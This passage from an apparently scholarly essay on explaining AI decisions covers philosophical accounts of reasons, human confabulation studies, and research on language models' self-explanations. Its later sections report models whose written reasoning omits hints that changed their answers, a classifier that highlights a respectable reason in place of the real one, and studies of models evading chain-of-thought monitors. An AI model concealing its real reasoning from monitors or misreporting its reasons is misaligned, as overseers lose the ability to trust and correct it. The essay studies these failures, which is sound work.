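Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "principle of explanatory optimism" for the hope that few important concepts are alien. The strong form claims that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. They present it as a conjecture that mechanistic interpretability needs, without arguing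 that it is true, and ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

The strong principle will be difficult to make precise, because "understand" could mean too little or too much. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out every multiplication in a network with a billion weights. If that counts as understanding, the principle is nearly trivial. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead tie understanding to compression, so that a good explanation is shorter than the behaviour it explains and still lets somebody predict new cases. By that standard, a table of random verdicts has no explanation, but it isn't alien either, because no machine could compress it any better than people can. An alien concept would have to give the machine a shortcut that people could never learn to use.

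The philosopher Beatrice Fazi disagrees with the optimists and claims that machine abstraction is incommensurable with human abstraction. This is hard to reconcile with the modular addition case, where researchers translated a network's method into a few lines of mathematics, but it is harder to dismiss if the claim is only about large networks. Researchers publish the algorithms they manage to decode, so the published cases would look intelligible even if other networks' algorithms were not. People also completely understood the mathematics of modular addition beforehand, but they have no such understanding of face recognition.

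Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues among the evidence that networks rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. Ilyas and colleagues argued that image classifiers use patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see. Such patterns are possible because tiny differences can add up across many pixels. Suppose that each of 100,000 pixels is on average 0.005 brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that each pixel varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference in any one pixel is a fortieth of that standard deviation, too small for anyone to notice. Summed over the whole picture, the difference is 500, while the standard deviation of the sum is only 0.2 × √100,000, or about 63, so a network that adds up the brightness would almost never confuse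 the two animals.

We can't see this pattern, but it isn't alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because we can describe it, as the last paragraph did. Real patterns needn't be so simple. If the network's rule gave each pixel a different weight for no reason we could summarise, we could print the weights and use a computer to predict the network's answers, but we still wouldn't know what about cats made the rule work.

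One way to test whether an unfamiliar concept is alien is to try teaching it. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. This is a favourable case for the view that people can learn a machine's concepts, because grandmasters have spent their lives learning chess patterns, use the same board and rules as the program, and can check a new idea by playing it out. A bank clerk faced with an unfamiliar feature of a credit model has none of these advantages.

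John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people should coin new words for machine concepts instead of forcing them into the existing vocabulary. Our bank might call h1 "overhang" and define it as the amount by which debt exceeds income. Its staff would then avoid the mistaken labels "restaurant owner" and "large debt", and a new employee who had learned the word could predict which applicants have an overhang before looking at the network. Whether people can make such predictions is a fair test of any coined word. The scoring of automatic labels already uses a version of this test, but with a language model making the predictions. A word that only a language model can use correctly would help sort a network's features, but it would not bring them into C_H.

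The bank could also use the word "overhang" in a refusal letter if it included the definition, because the applicant can calculate his own overhang. But if a hospital's network flagged a patient's scan because of a pattern spread over 100,000 pixels, naming the pattern would not give her anything she could check.

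## Explaining outputs by reasons, beliefs and goals

When people explain what somebody did, they usually give reasons as well as causes. Suppose the bank officer is stricter when she has slept badly, and after a bad night she refuses our applicant because his debts exceed his income. Her tiredness helped cause the refusal, since she would have approved him on a better day, but her reason for refusing him was the size of his debts relative to his income. Philosophers call this her motivating reason. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an act, whether or not anybody acts on it. If people with his debts seldom repay, the bank has a normative reason to refuse him, even if the officer doesn't know it.

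Someone can have a motivating reason to do something he shouldn't. In an example from *Justifiability and AI* by Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the blood service will test it and tell him the result. That reason explains his act, but on balance he shouldn't have donated, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

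Philosophers disagree about whether motivating reasons are facts or states of mind. If the applicant's debts turn out to be a clerical error, the officer can't have acted on the fact that he had debts, but she still had a reason. Freitag, in *Reasons and 'because'*, distinguishes using "because" to cite a supposed fact that explains an act from using it to express the agent's own belief. He concludes that reasons are mental states. If he is right, a network without beliefs has no motivating reasons. Even if reasons are facts, the case for attributing them to a network is weaker than it might seem, because an agent still has to take the fact as counting in favour of the act.

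The dispute is mostly about motivating reasons. The other two notions, causes and normative reasons, are easier to apply. Networks contain causes by Woodward's test, and there can be good normative reasons for a refusal whether it comes from a person or a machine.

### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks which assumptions help us predict what a machine will do, rather than what its inner states really are. He describes three "stances". From the physical stance, we predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the design stance, we rely on how its parts are meant to work, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw instead of calculating the motion of its atoms. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it should do, given its beliefs and desires.

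Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. To predict its next move from the physical stance, we would have to calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits. From the design stance, we would have to follow millions of lines of code. From the intentional stance, we assume it wants to win and knows the rules and the position. We then list the 20 or 30 legal moves, rank them from best to worst, and expect one of the top few. We lose some accuracy but save a lot of work. Dennett calls anything we can usefully predict this way an intentional system, and he sees no point in asking whether its beliefs are literal or metaphorical.

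The stance isn't always useful, as the loan network shows. We could say that the network wants to avoid defaults and believes that people who pay late tend to default. A rational lender with that goal and belief would probably make an exception for a wealthy applicant whose two late payments were due to a bank holiday, but the network would refuse her. We could correct the prediction by attributing stranger beliefs to the network, but the two-part rule is shorter and already predicts every verdict.

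### Judging a decision by beliefs and goals

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022) uses Dennett's idea to defend explanations that are unfaithful to a network's computation. He is concerned only with explanations that help people judge whether a decision was justified. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a machine takes over a job from a person, we should hold it to the norms for people in that job, unless something outweighs this.
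2. We usually judge people's decisions from short statements of what they believed and wanted.
3. Such statements are enough because they are brief and help us predict what the decision-maker would do in other cases.
4. Some explanations of networks have the same two properties, and we can usefully read them as statements of beliefs and goals.
5. These explanations are therefore often enough for judging a network's decision, even if they don't describe how the network computed it.

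The first premise raises the question of whether people and machines should be held to the same standard. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that they should not, because they are not equally opaque.

Zerilli imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. Residents would find scans of the councillors' brains before the vote less useful than a statement that the council wants to preserve recreational facilities and believes the ban will protect them.

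Prediction matters in the third premise because it lets us check the explanation. If the council has stated its real motive, we can expect it to oppose a tower beside a park more strongly than one beside a motorway. If it opposes only one developer's towers, we should doubt the statement. Zerilli adds that prediction isn't enough, since a perfect simulation of the council could predict every vote without helping anyone understand why the council voted that way.

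Zerilli illustrates the fourth premise with a network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to predict whether he will reoffend. We can treat those facts as the network's beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations it learned in training as its standing beliefs. One standing belief might be that a prisoner is high-risk if he is over 21 and his offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale. Somebody who knew this could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence rated 7 would get a low-risk score. The network's goal is to assign a score. Zerilli admits that this goal is trivial compared with wanting to win at chess, because attributing it comes close to saying that the network wants to do what it does.

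Another of his examples is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. His view works well here, because the explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" shows that the classifier had a bad basis for its answer, even though it describes no particular calculation.

The last step is a problem because two explanations can predict the same decisions and lead to opposite judgments. Zerilli considers a model that scores prisoners on age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, but doesn't use race itself. He grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but says it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. However, a judge deciding whether the model used race would get the wrong answer from it. She could find the mistake by inventing two prisoners who differ only in race, because the explanation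 predicts different scores for them and the model gives them the same score. The argument works much better if "tracking the system's behaviour" includes cases like these, chosen to separate rival explanations, and it still wouldn't require anyone to look at the hidden units.

Zerilli also says that a brief, predictive explanation without mental vocabulary would do just as well. "The network refuses anyone with two late payments" is such an explanation. His argument therefore supports short explanations that predict behaviour, but gives little reason to phrase them in terms of beliefs and desires.

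He accepts that such explanations are not enough for some purposes. Engineers repairing a malfunction have to know how the system works. And sometimes we know what a system "believes" without knowing what to make of it. A system could learn, for example, that pneumonia patients recover better if they also have asthma. The likely explanation is that hospitals treat these patients more aggressively, so a doctor who sent them home as low-risk would be making a dangerous mistake.

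### The person who acts on the output

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue for reason explanations from the position of the person using the system. In their example, if Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, we can blame him. But if a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reason, there may be nobody to blame, since perhaps neither its makers nor its users could have foreseen it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

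Baum and colleagues would often address the responsibility gap by having a person make the final decision. But people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know. If Herbert sees only that April's name is at the bottom of a list, he can't tell whether he is rejecting a weak candidate or taking part in discrimination. Baum and colleagues conclude that he needs an explanation, and that an explanation in terms of reasons is often best for him.

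Their argument is most persuasive when Herbert and the system disagree and each has information the other lacks. Suppose the system ranks April low because of a two-year gap in her employment, and Herbert knows from her interview that she spent those years running a clinic abroad. If the system reports the gap, he can combine the two facts and overrule the ranking. If he sees only the ranking, he might defer to it and make a decision that neither set of facts supports.

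Herbert needs to know which facts about April affected her ranking, so that he can judge whether they are good reasons to reject her. He could learn this from a causal explanation, even if the system had no motivating reason. The explanation would have to be faithful, because a merely plausible story about her employment record would leave him responsible for a decision whose real basis he didn't know. He therefore needs a more faithful explanation than Zerilli thinks justification usually requires.

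### Whether a network can have reasons of its own

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects the idea, shared by Zerilli and by Baum et al., that explanation methods give a model's reasons. He considers two families of views about what a reason explanation is and argues that neither fits these methods.

On causal or dispositional views, an agent's reasons are among the states that cause her act or dispose her to do it. Graff objects that it is unclear how such states in a black-box model could ground the normative attitudes that go with motivating reasons. The bank officer responds to debt and also takes it to count in favour of refusing a loan. If someone showed her that debtors repay as often as anyone else, she would have to change her practice or defend it. The loan network's state h1 responds to debt and causes refusals, but the network has no input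 for evidence about whether debt matters, and its weights stay the same until engineers retrain it.

Graff's first objection seems right for ordinary classifiers. A defender of networks could argue that a network treats debt as a reason simply by responding to it, but then a thermostat also has a reason to turn on the heating. Dennett might accept this, but it removes the distinction between a cause and a motivating reason that made reason explanations seem worth having.

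On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows what seemed good about an act from the agent's perspective. Anyone who gives one should be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the agent cares about the thing she cited. This assumes the agent has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

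We can test this by asking why it matters to the loan network that a man owes more than he earns. The weight on h1 reduced errors in training. This is a cause of the refusal, but it doesn't show the refusal in a positive light to anyone. Defaults cost the bank money, but that matters to the bank, not the network. We can go further with a chess computer. It protects its queen because losing the queen makes defeat more likely, and it "wants" to avoid defeat. Graff's second objection is therefore weaker for systems that pursue a goal in many different ways than for classifiers.

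Much of Zerilli's practical conclusion holds even if both objections succeed, because he never claimed that machines literally have beliefs and was willing to do without the vocabulary. Graff argues against the vocabulary because it may create false expectations and lead people to rely too much on the system. He recommends thinking of these methods as giving causal explanations instead.

Language models are harder to fit into his argument, which is about models' reasons for their classifications. If we ask a language model why debt matters, it can answer that the applicant may be unable to repay, and that default would harm both him and the bank. If we tell it that the debt was a clerical error, it can change its recommendation. The loan network can't do these things. But if we ask the same language model to play a lender who cares only about growth, it can defend lending to almost anybody.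 We would need to know which concerns, if any, persist across these roles and influence what the model does. The main issue becomes whether the model's answers are accurate, as Graff requires, and their fluency doesn't show that they are.

In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, should aim at propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. Researchers would find and log sentences in our language that describe a system's goals and its model of the world. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) report in *Explaining neural networks with reasons* that Chalmers regards this as highly nontrivial and says that no broad and reliable techniques exist yet.

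Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in a language model that is active whenever a loan applicant is likely to repay. The pattern could be a belief that he will repay, a goal that he repay, or neither. To tell them apart, she would have to study what the pattern does. A belief should change when the evidence changes, while a goal should stay the same and the model should adapt its choice of means. If changing the pattern altered one recommendation but none of the model's other answers about the applicant, it would hardly count as either a belief or a goal.

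Hornischer and Leitgeb offer their own method as a first step. It computes a "reasons vector" for each neuron and measures how strongly that vector supports various propositions, such as that a picture shows the digit 2 or that a text is negative. This might help to find the contents of a network's attitudes, but it isn't enough to find the attitudes themselves. A high thermometer reading supports the proposition that a patient has a fever, even though the thermometer has no beliefs about the patient.

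### Justifying a decision without explaining it

If motivating reasons are unavailable, we might try to judge automated decisions by normative reasons alone, as Babic and colleagues argue we can. They say people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

Understanding how something works is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. A simple, transparent system for allocating organs would lose our trust if we could see that it penalised people for driving red sports cars.

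Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with an appeal court, where the judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what actually motivated him. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are presented as giving a motivating reason. Babic and colleagues argue that they don't, and want people to defend the decision itself on moral grounds instead. In their example, Tom is a Black patient placed 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. Every white patient is ahead of every Black one, although the Black patients are all young and healthy and the white patients are all older and in poor health. Tom needs to know whether anything could justify that distribution. His need, his chance of surviving surgery and the fairness of the procedure are relevant to that question, but the weights of the model that ranked him are not.

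This is a good account of what Tom is owed. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) similarly note in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people ask why an outcome was right as well as how the system produced it. Taylor (2023) doubts in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that automated systems can supply what people want from a right to explanation.

But Babic and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the court comparison. If the trial judge took a bribe, his motive matters however well he argued. Similarly, a skin cancer classifier that relies on coloured patches, like the one in the previous section, could perform well in the hospital where its training pictures came from. Its record there would seem to justify using it, but it could fail in a hospital that used patches differently. We sometimes have to know what a system relies on to know whether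 it will stay reliable.

Buijsman (2026) adds in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a reliable model may not lead to reliable decisions when people make the final choice. He cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The AI system was right 86% of the time. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in most disagreements with the system. Professional recruiters in a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua had the opposite problem. Those who worked with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

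These studies show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman accepts that current explanations are usually inadequate. He suggests giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to what happened inside the system.

### What people read into an explanation

People attribute beliefs and aims to things even when nobody has suggested any. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants geometric shapes in motion, and the participants described the shapes as having emotions and intentions. Psychologists call this social attribution. Movement was enough to make people talk this way, though that doesn't prove that anyone thought the shapes had minds. De Graaf and Malle, whom Miller cites, expect people to want explanations of artificial agents in the same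 terms.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that even a faithful explanation can mislead users who attribute beliefs to the model. For example, if a translation program always uses the masculine form for doctors, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

They examine models that classify texts in two steps. A selector m_s highlights some of the words in a text x, and a predictor m_p classifies the text from those words alone:

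m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means blanking out the words outside the highlight. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful explanations because the predictor provably receives no other words. A reader naturally assumes that the selector picks the important words and that the predictor then uses their meaning to make its prediction.

Training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the selector learns to highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. Given "Slow start but a wonderful ending", it highlights "Slow", and the predictor answers "positive" because the highlighted word comes first. The highlight is faithful in the accepted sense, since "Slow" was the only word the predictor received. But the selector had already classified the review and encoded the result in the position of the highlighted word. Jacovi and Goldberg call this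 a Trojan explanation.

To find out whether real models could be doing this, they trained a separate classifier to guess a model's output from the pattern of highlighted positions, without the words. They then tried to guess it from features such as the numbers of commas, dashes and capital letters in the highlighted text. They tested methods by Lei and colleagues (2016) and Bastings and colleagues (2019), and a later method, FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor separately. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for AG News (news stories on four topics) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews).

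| Basis for the guess | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Pattern alone, Lei | 41.4 | 69.1 |
| Pattern alone, Bastings | 42.4 | – |
| Pattern alone, FRESH | 35.4 | 54.2 |
| Punctuation and similar features, full text | 41.4 | 51.2 |
| Same features, Lei highlights | 46.8 | 57.8 |
| Same features, Bastings highlights | 47.7 | – |
| Same features, FRESH highlights | 43.3 | 52.5 |

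The patterns clearly carry information about the output but, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictors use it. Text length could explain some of the link, since a pattern shows how long the text is and stories on some topics may be longer than others. Such features can matter a lot: punctuation counts from the full AG News stories already allow 41.4% correct guesses. Highlighting adds between 2 and 6 points to that, a smaller gain than the one over chance but harder to dismiss.

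A highlight can mislead even when it doesn't encode the label. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to imitate the highlights people choose, and people avoid giving such an offensive reason. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". Zerilli thought we could assume good faith because supervised systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. This selector has no motives, but its training rewarded it for highlighting a respectable reason instead of the real one.

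Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that explanations need more than faithfulness. An explanation has what they call aligned faithfulness if it accurately describes the causal steps behind an output and those steps match the intentions that people will read into it. Readers might take a highlighted part of the input as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything needed for it, or as evidence chosen afterwards to support the decision. A model that selects the highlight before making its prediction can't guarantee either, because its selector may already have determined the output in a way the highlight doesn't reveal.

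Their remedy is to reverse the order. The predictor first classifies the full text, and the selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same predictor to the same answer. The software checks that the highlight does so. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and the explanation does not reduce accuracy. Readers can correctly take the highlight as evidence.

Many highlights can pass this check, so Jacovi and Goldberg use a foil to choose between them. The user picks a different answer, the foil, and a highlight that she thinks supports it. If the predictor gives the foil as its answer for that highlight, the software finds the fewest extra words that restore the original answer. In one example, a model labelled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. It gave the right label when given only the body of the story. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or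 "Users" from the headline was enough to restore the wrong label.

The remedy still doesn't show which words decided the output. In the Iran review, a predictor given the full text could have output "negative" because of "Iran". If it also outputs "negative" when given only "disappointed", highlighting that word passes the check. A reader would then be right to take "disappointed" as enough evidence for the output, but wrong to take it as the predictor's reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reveal the difference, but only if someone thinks to try it.

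It's also uncertain what readers will assume a highlight means. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled the possible readings themselves, and they say that people's expectations depend heavily on the task and on what the explanation is for. A designer who wants a highlight to match those expectations first has to find out what its readers take it to mean.

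## How people and language models account for their own answers

When a bank officer tells a loan applicant that she refused him because of his debts, he assumes she knows her own reasons. Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about their reasons and still answer without hesitation. They call it confabulation when someone gives a false account of themselves without meaning to deceive anyone.

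### What people get wrong about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

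In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But nobody reported an influence for some cues, and for others, more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been affected.

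Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice usually judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than consult a memory of how they made it. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties and checked that none of his enemies had been there.

If that is right, a stranger should be able to explain the choice equally well. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. A second group, the observers, never saw the file and guessed how such facts would affect ratings.

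| Rating | Correlation between readers' and observers' reports | Correlation between readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows which facts ought to matter, and so were the observers (0.98). For the other three ratings, the readers' reports had almost no relation to what had influenced their judgments. Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the exact values are unreliable, but the readers clearly did no better than people who had never read the file.

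Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even after counting what participants said in later interviews, the researchers estimated that they had noticed no more than 26% of the swaps.

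Some participants justified the swapped photograph with a feature that only that face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde, which can't have been a reason for their original choice. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs equally confident, detailed and emotional. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have noticed such a swap.

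The basic effect has been replicated. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version of the experiment in Singapore in which people immediately noticed 16.9% of swaps.

### What people get right

The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers usually examine a row of stockings from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before, and all the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. She considers only quality, so she is right to deny that position influenced her. Newell and Shanks compare her to somebody who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that person.

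*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from 2025, makes the related objection that sceptics have tested whether people know the causes of their deciding, when introspection is about the deciding itself. Both objections defend the shopper's honesty and perhaps her self-knowledge, but her answer would still be a poor guide for the manufacturer, who would wrongly conclude from it that the fourth pair was better made.

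Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people turned out no better. They also noted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies don't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people warned in advance to pay attention.

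Later experiments suggest that attention does help. When Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the swapping experiment, expert interviewers helped some participants describe how they had made a choice. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps.

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet about it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, as they chose between pictures on a screen. Their pupils widened when the computer showed the rejected picture, whether or not they reported anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the swaps but hesitate to mention them. Pupils could also widen without the person becoming aware of the swap, so this evidence alone doesn't settle what the participants knew. But participants also later identified some swaps that they hadn't reported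 at the time. If people often stay silent out of politeness or indifference, choice blindness experiments reveal less about self-knowledge than they first seemed to, although people still gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

The best evidence that people know something about their own choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which used a task much closer to the bank officer's job. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. When people chose between films, it was 0.57.

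About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the method correctly, compared with the one in six expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues repeated the comparison with observers. This time the observers saw all the choices one participant had made, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. The participants still reported their own weights more accurately, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. General knowledge about how people choose homes can't explain this gap, because the observers had that knowledge too.

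These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. Everything that mattered to the renters was on a list in front of them, and they knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody tested whether a home's position on the screen had swayed them. The bank officer can probably say roughly how she weighed debt against income, but she is less likely to know that she was stricter because she had slept badly.

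### Why a language model is a special case

A language model learns by predicting the next token in text, and people wrote much of that text to explain what they or others had done. Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to "because his debts exceed his income" after a question about a refused loan, regardless of what the model would compute if it had to decide on the loan itself. The model can therefore learn to make decisions and to explain decisions as two separate skills, and this part of its training doesn't reward it for making the two agree.

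A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it computed that answer, even in simple addition. In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model outputs the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

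But when somebody asks the model how it got 95, its reply is that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it would give the right answer. The account is partly true of the model, which does combine the 6 with the 9, but the paths that Anthropic found don't carry anything.

A child who says she carried the one has usually done so, because her teacher gave her those words as instructions and she learned to add by following them. The model learned the words from people's descriptions of addition, but it learned to add separately, by reducing its errors in predicting sums. This one example doesn't show how often models misdescribe themselves, particularly since Anthropic said its tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

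### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

The model gave its account of carrying after its answer, just as the shoppers explained their choice after making it. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, could be more informative than an explanation given afterward, because the earlier words become part of the input the model uses to produce the later ones.

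Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer in much the same way that Nisbett and Wilson tested students who had memorized word pairs. They change something in the prompt that should be irrelevant, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential test of this kind in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the wrong option on grounds that looked relevant to the question, as the students had when they talked about their mothers' detergent. In a different test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage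 points when a user suggested a wrong answer in the prompt.

Those models weren't trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that were. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was "A". When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released newer models, so these figures are a baseline and don't describe current systems.

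The first figure covers only answers that a hint had changed, so it does not show that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. A chain of thought can leave out the hint and still record other steps accurately. The omission can still matter a great deal. If a model advising the bank approved a loan because a note in the file said that the manager favoured the applicant, the bank would want to know, even if the rest of the reasoning was sensible.

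### When a model needs its written reasoning

The models Chen and colleagues tested mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This suggests that written reasoning may be less reliable for difficult tasks, but the result might be different if the model had to reason in writing to reach its answer. A hint supplies the answer, so the model can use it without working anything out in writing, even on a very hard question.

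There is good reason to expect such cases, because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out one after another before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result and reading it back lets the network continue the calculation over many tokens.

A model asked to multiply 3,847 by 962 might write the partial products 3,462,300, 230,820 and 7,694, and then add them to get 3,700,814. We can intervene on this chain of thought, as we did on the loan network's hidden units, by changing 230,820 to 330,820 and letting the model continue. If the model relies on what is written, it should answer 3,800,814. If it still answers 3,700,814, it has either corrected our error or obtained the product in some other way.

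In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning that language models write before answering, cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The answers changed often on some tasks and rarely on others, so how much they depended on the written reasoning varied by task.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model writes to rationalise an answer from reasoning that it needs to compute the answer. When a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, the models needed substantial help to hide what they were doing from a monitor, a second system that read the text.

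A model's written reasoning supports a limited kind of trust. If a model has to write out a long plan in order to follow it, a reader has a good chance of seeing the plan. The reader may still miss a small influence that needs no working out, such as a hint or a prejudice about an applicant's name, and a refused applicant often cares about such influences. The advantage also may not last, since a model that can do more without writing has less need to reveal its steps. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra.

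### Whether a model can detect its own internal states

A model could describe itself accurately in two ways. It could infer what it probably did from its training text and its own earlier output, which is roughly what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Or its description could depend on the internal state it describes. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the internal state without leaving any clue in the text.

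In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could detect a concept inserted into their activations. He recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Claude Opus 4, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when he added the pattern at the layer and strength that worked best.

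The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model couldn't have read the answer there. Its report therefore sometimes depended on the state it described, which inference from text can't explain. But the model failed in about four trials out of five, and the experiment tested only single concepts that a researcher had inserted. Noticing an unusual pattern is also much simpler than knowing which of many considerations led to a decision.

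Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped-photograph experiment. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually said the word was a mistake. When he repeated the test and also added the pattern for that word to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it.

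The model seems to have compared the word with some trace of what it had been about to say, and to have misjudged the word when the researcher altered that trace. Johansson's participants also had some trace of their original choice, since a few described the face they had actually picked, but most accepted the wrong photograph even though no one had tampered with their memories.

### How far the likeness to human confabulation goes

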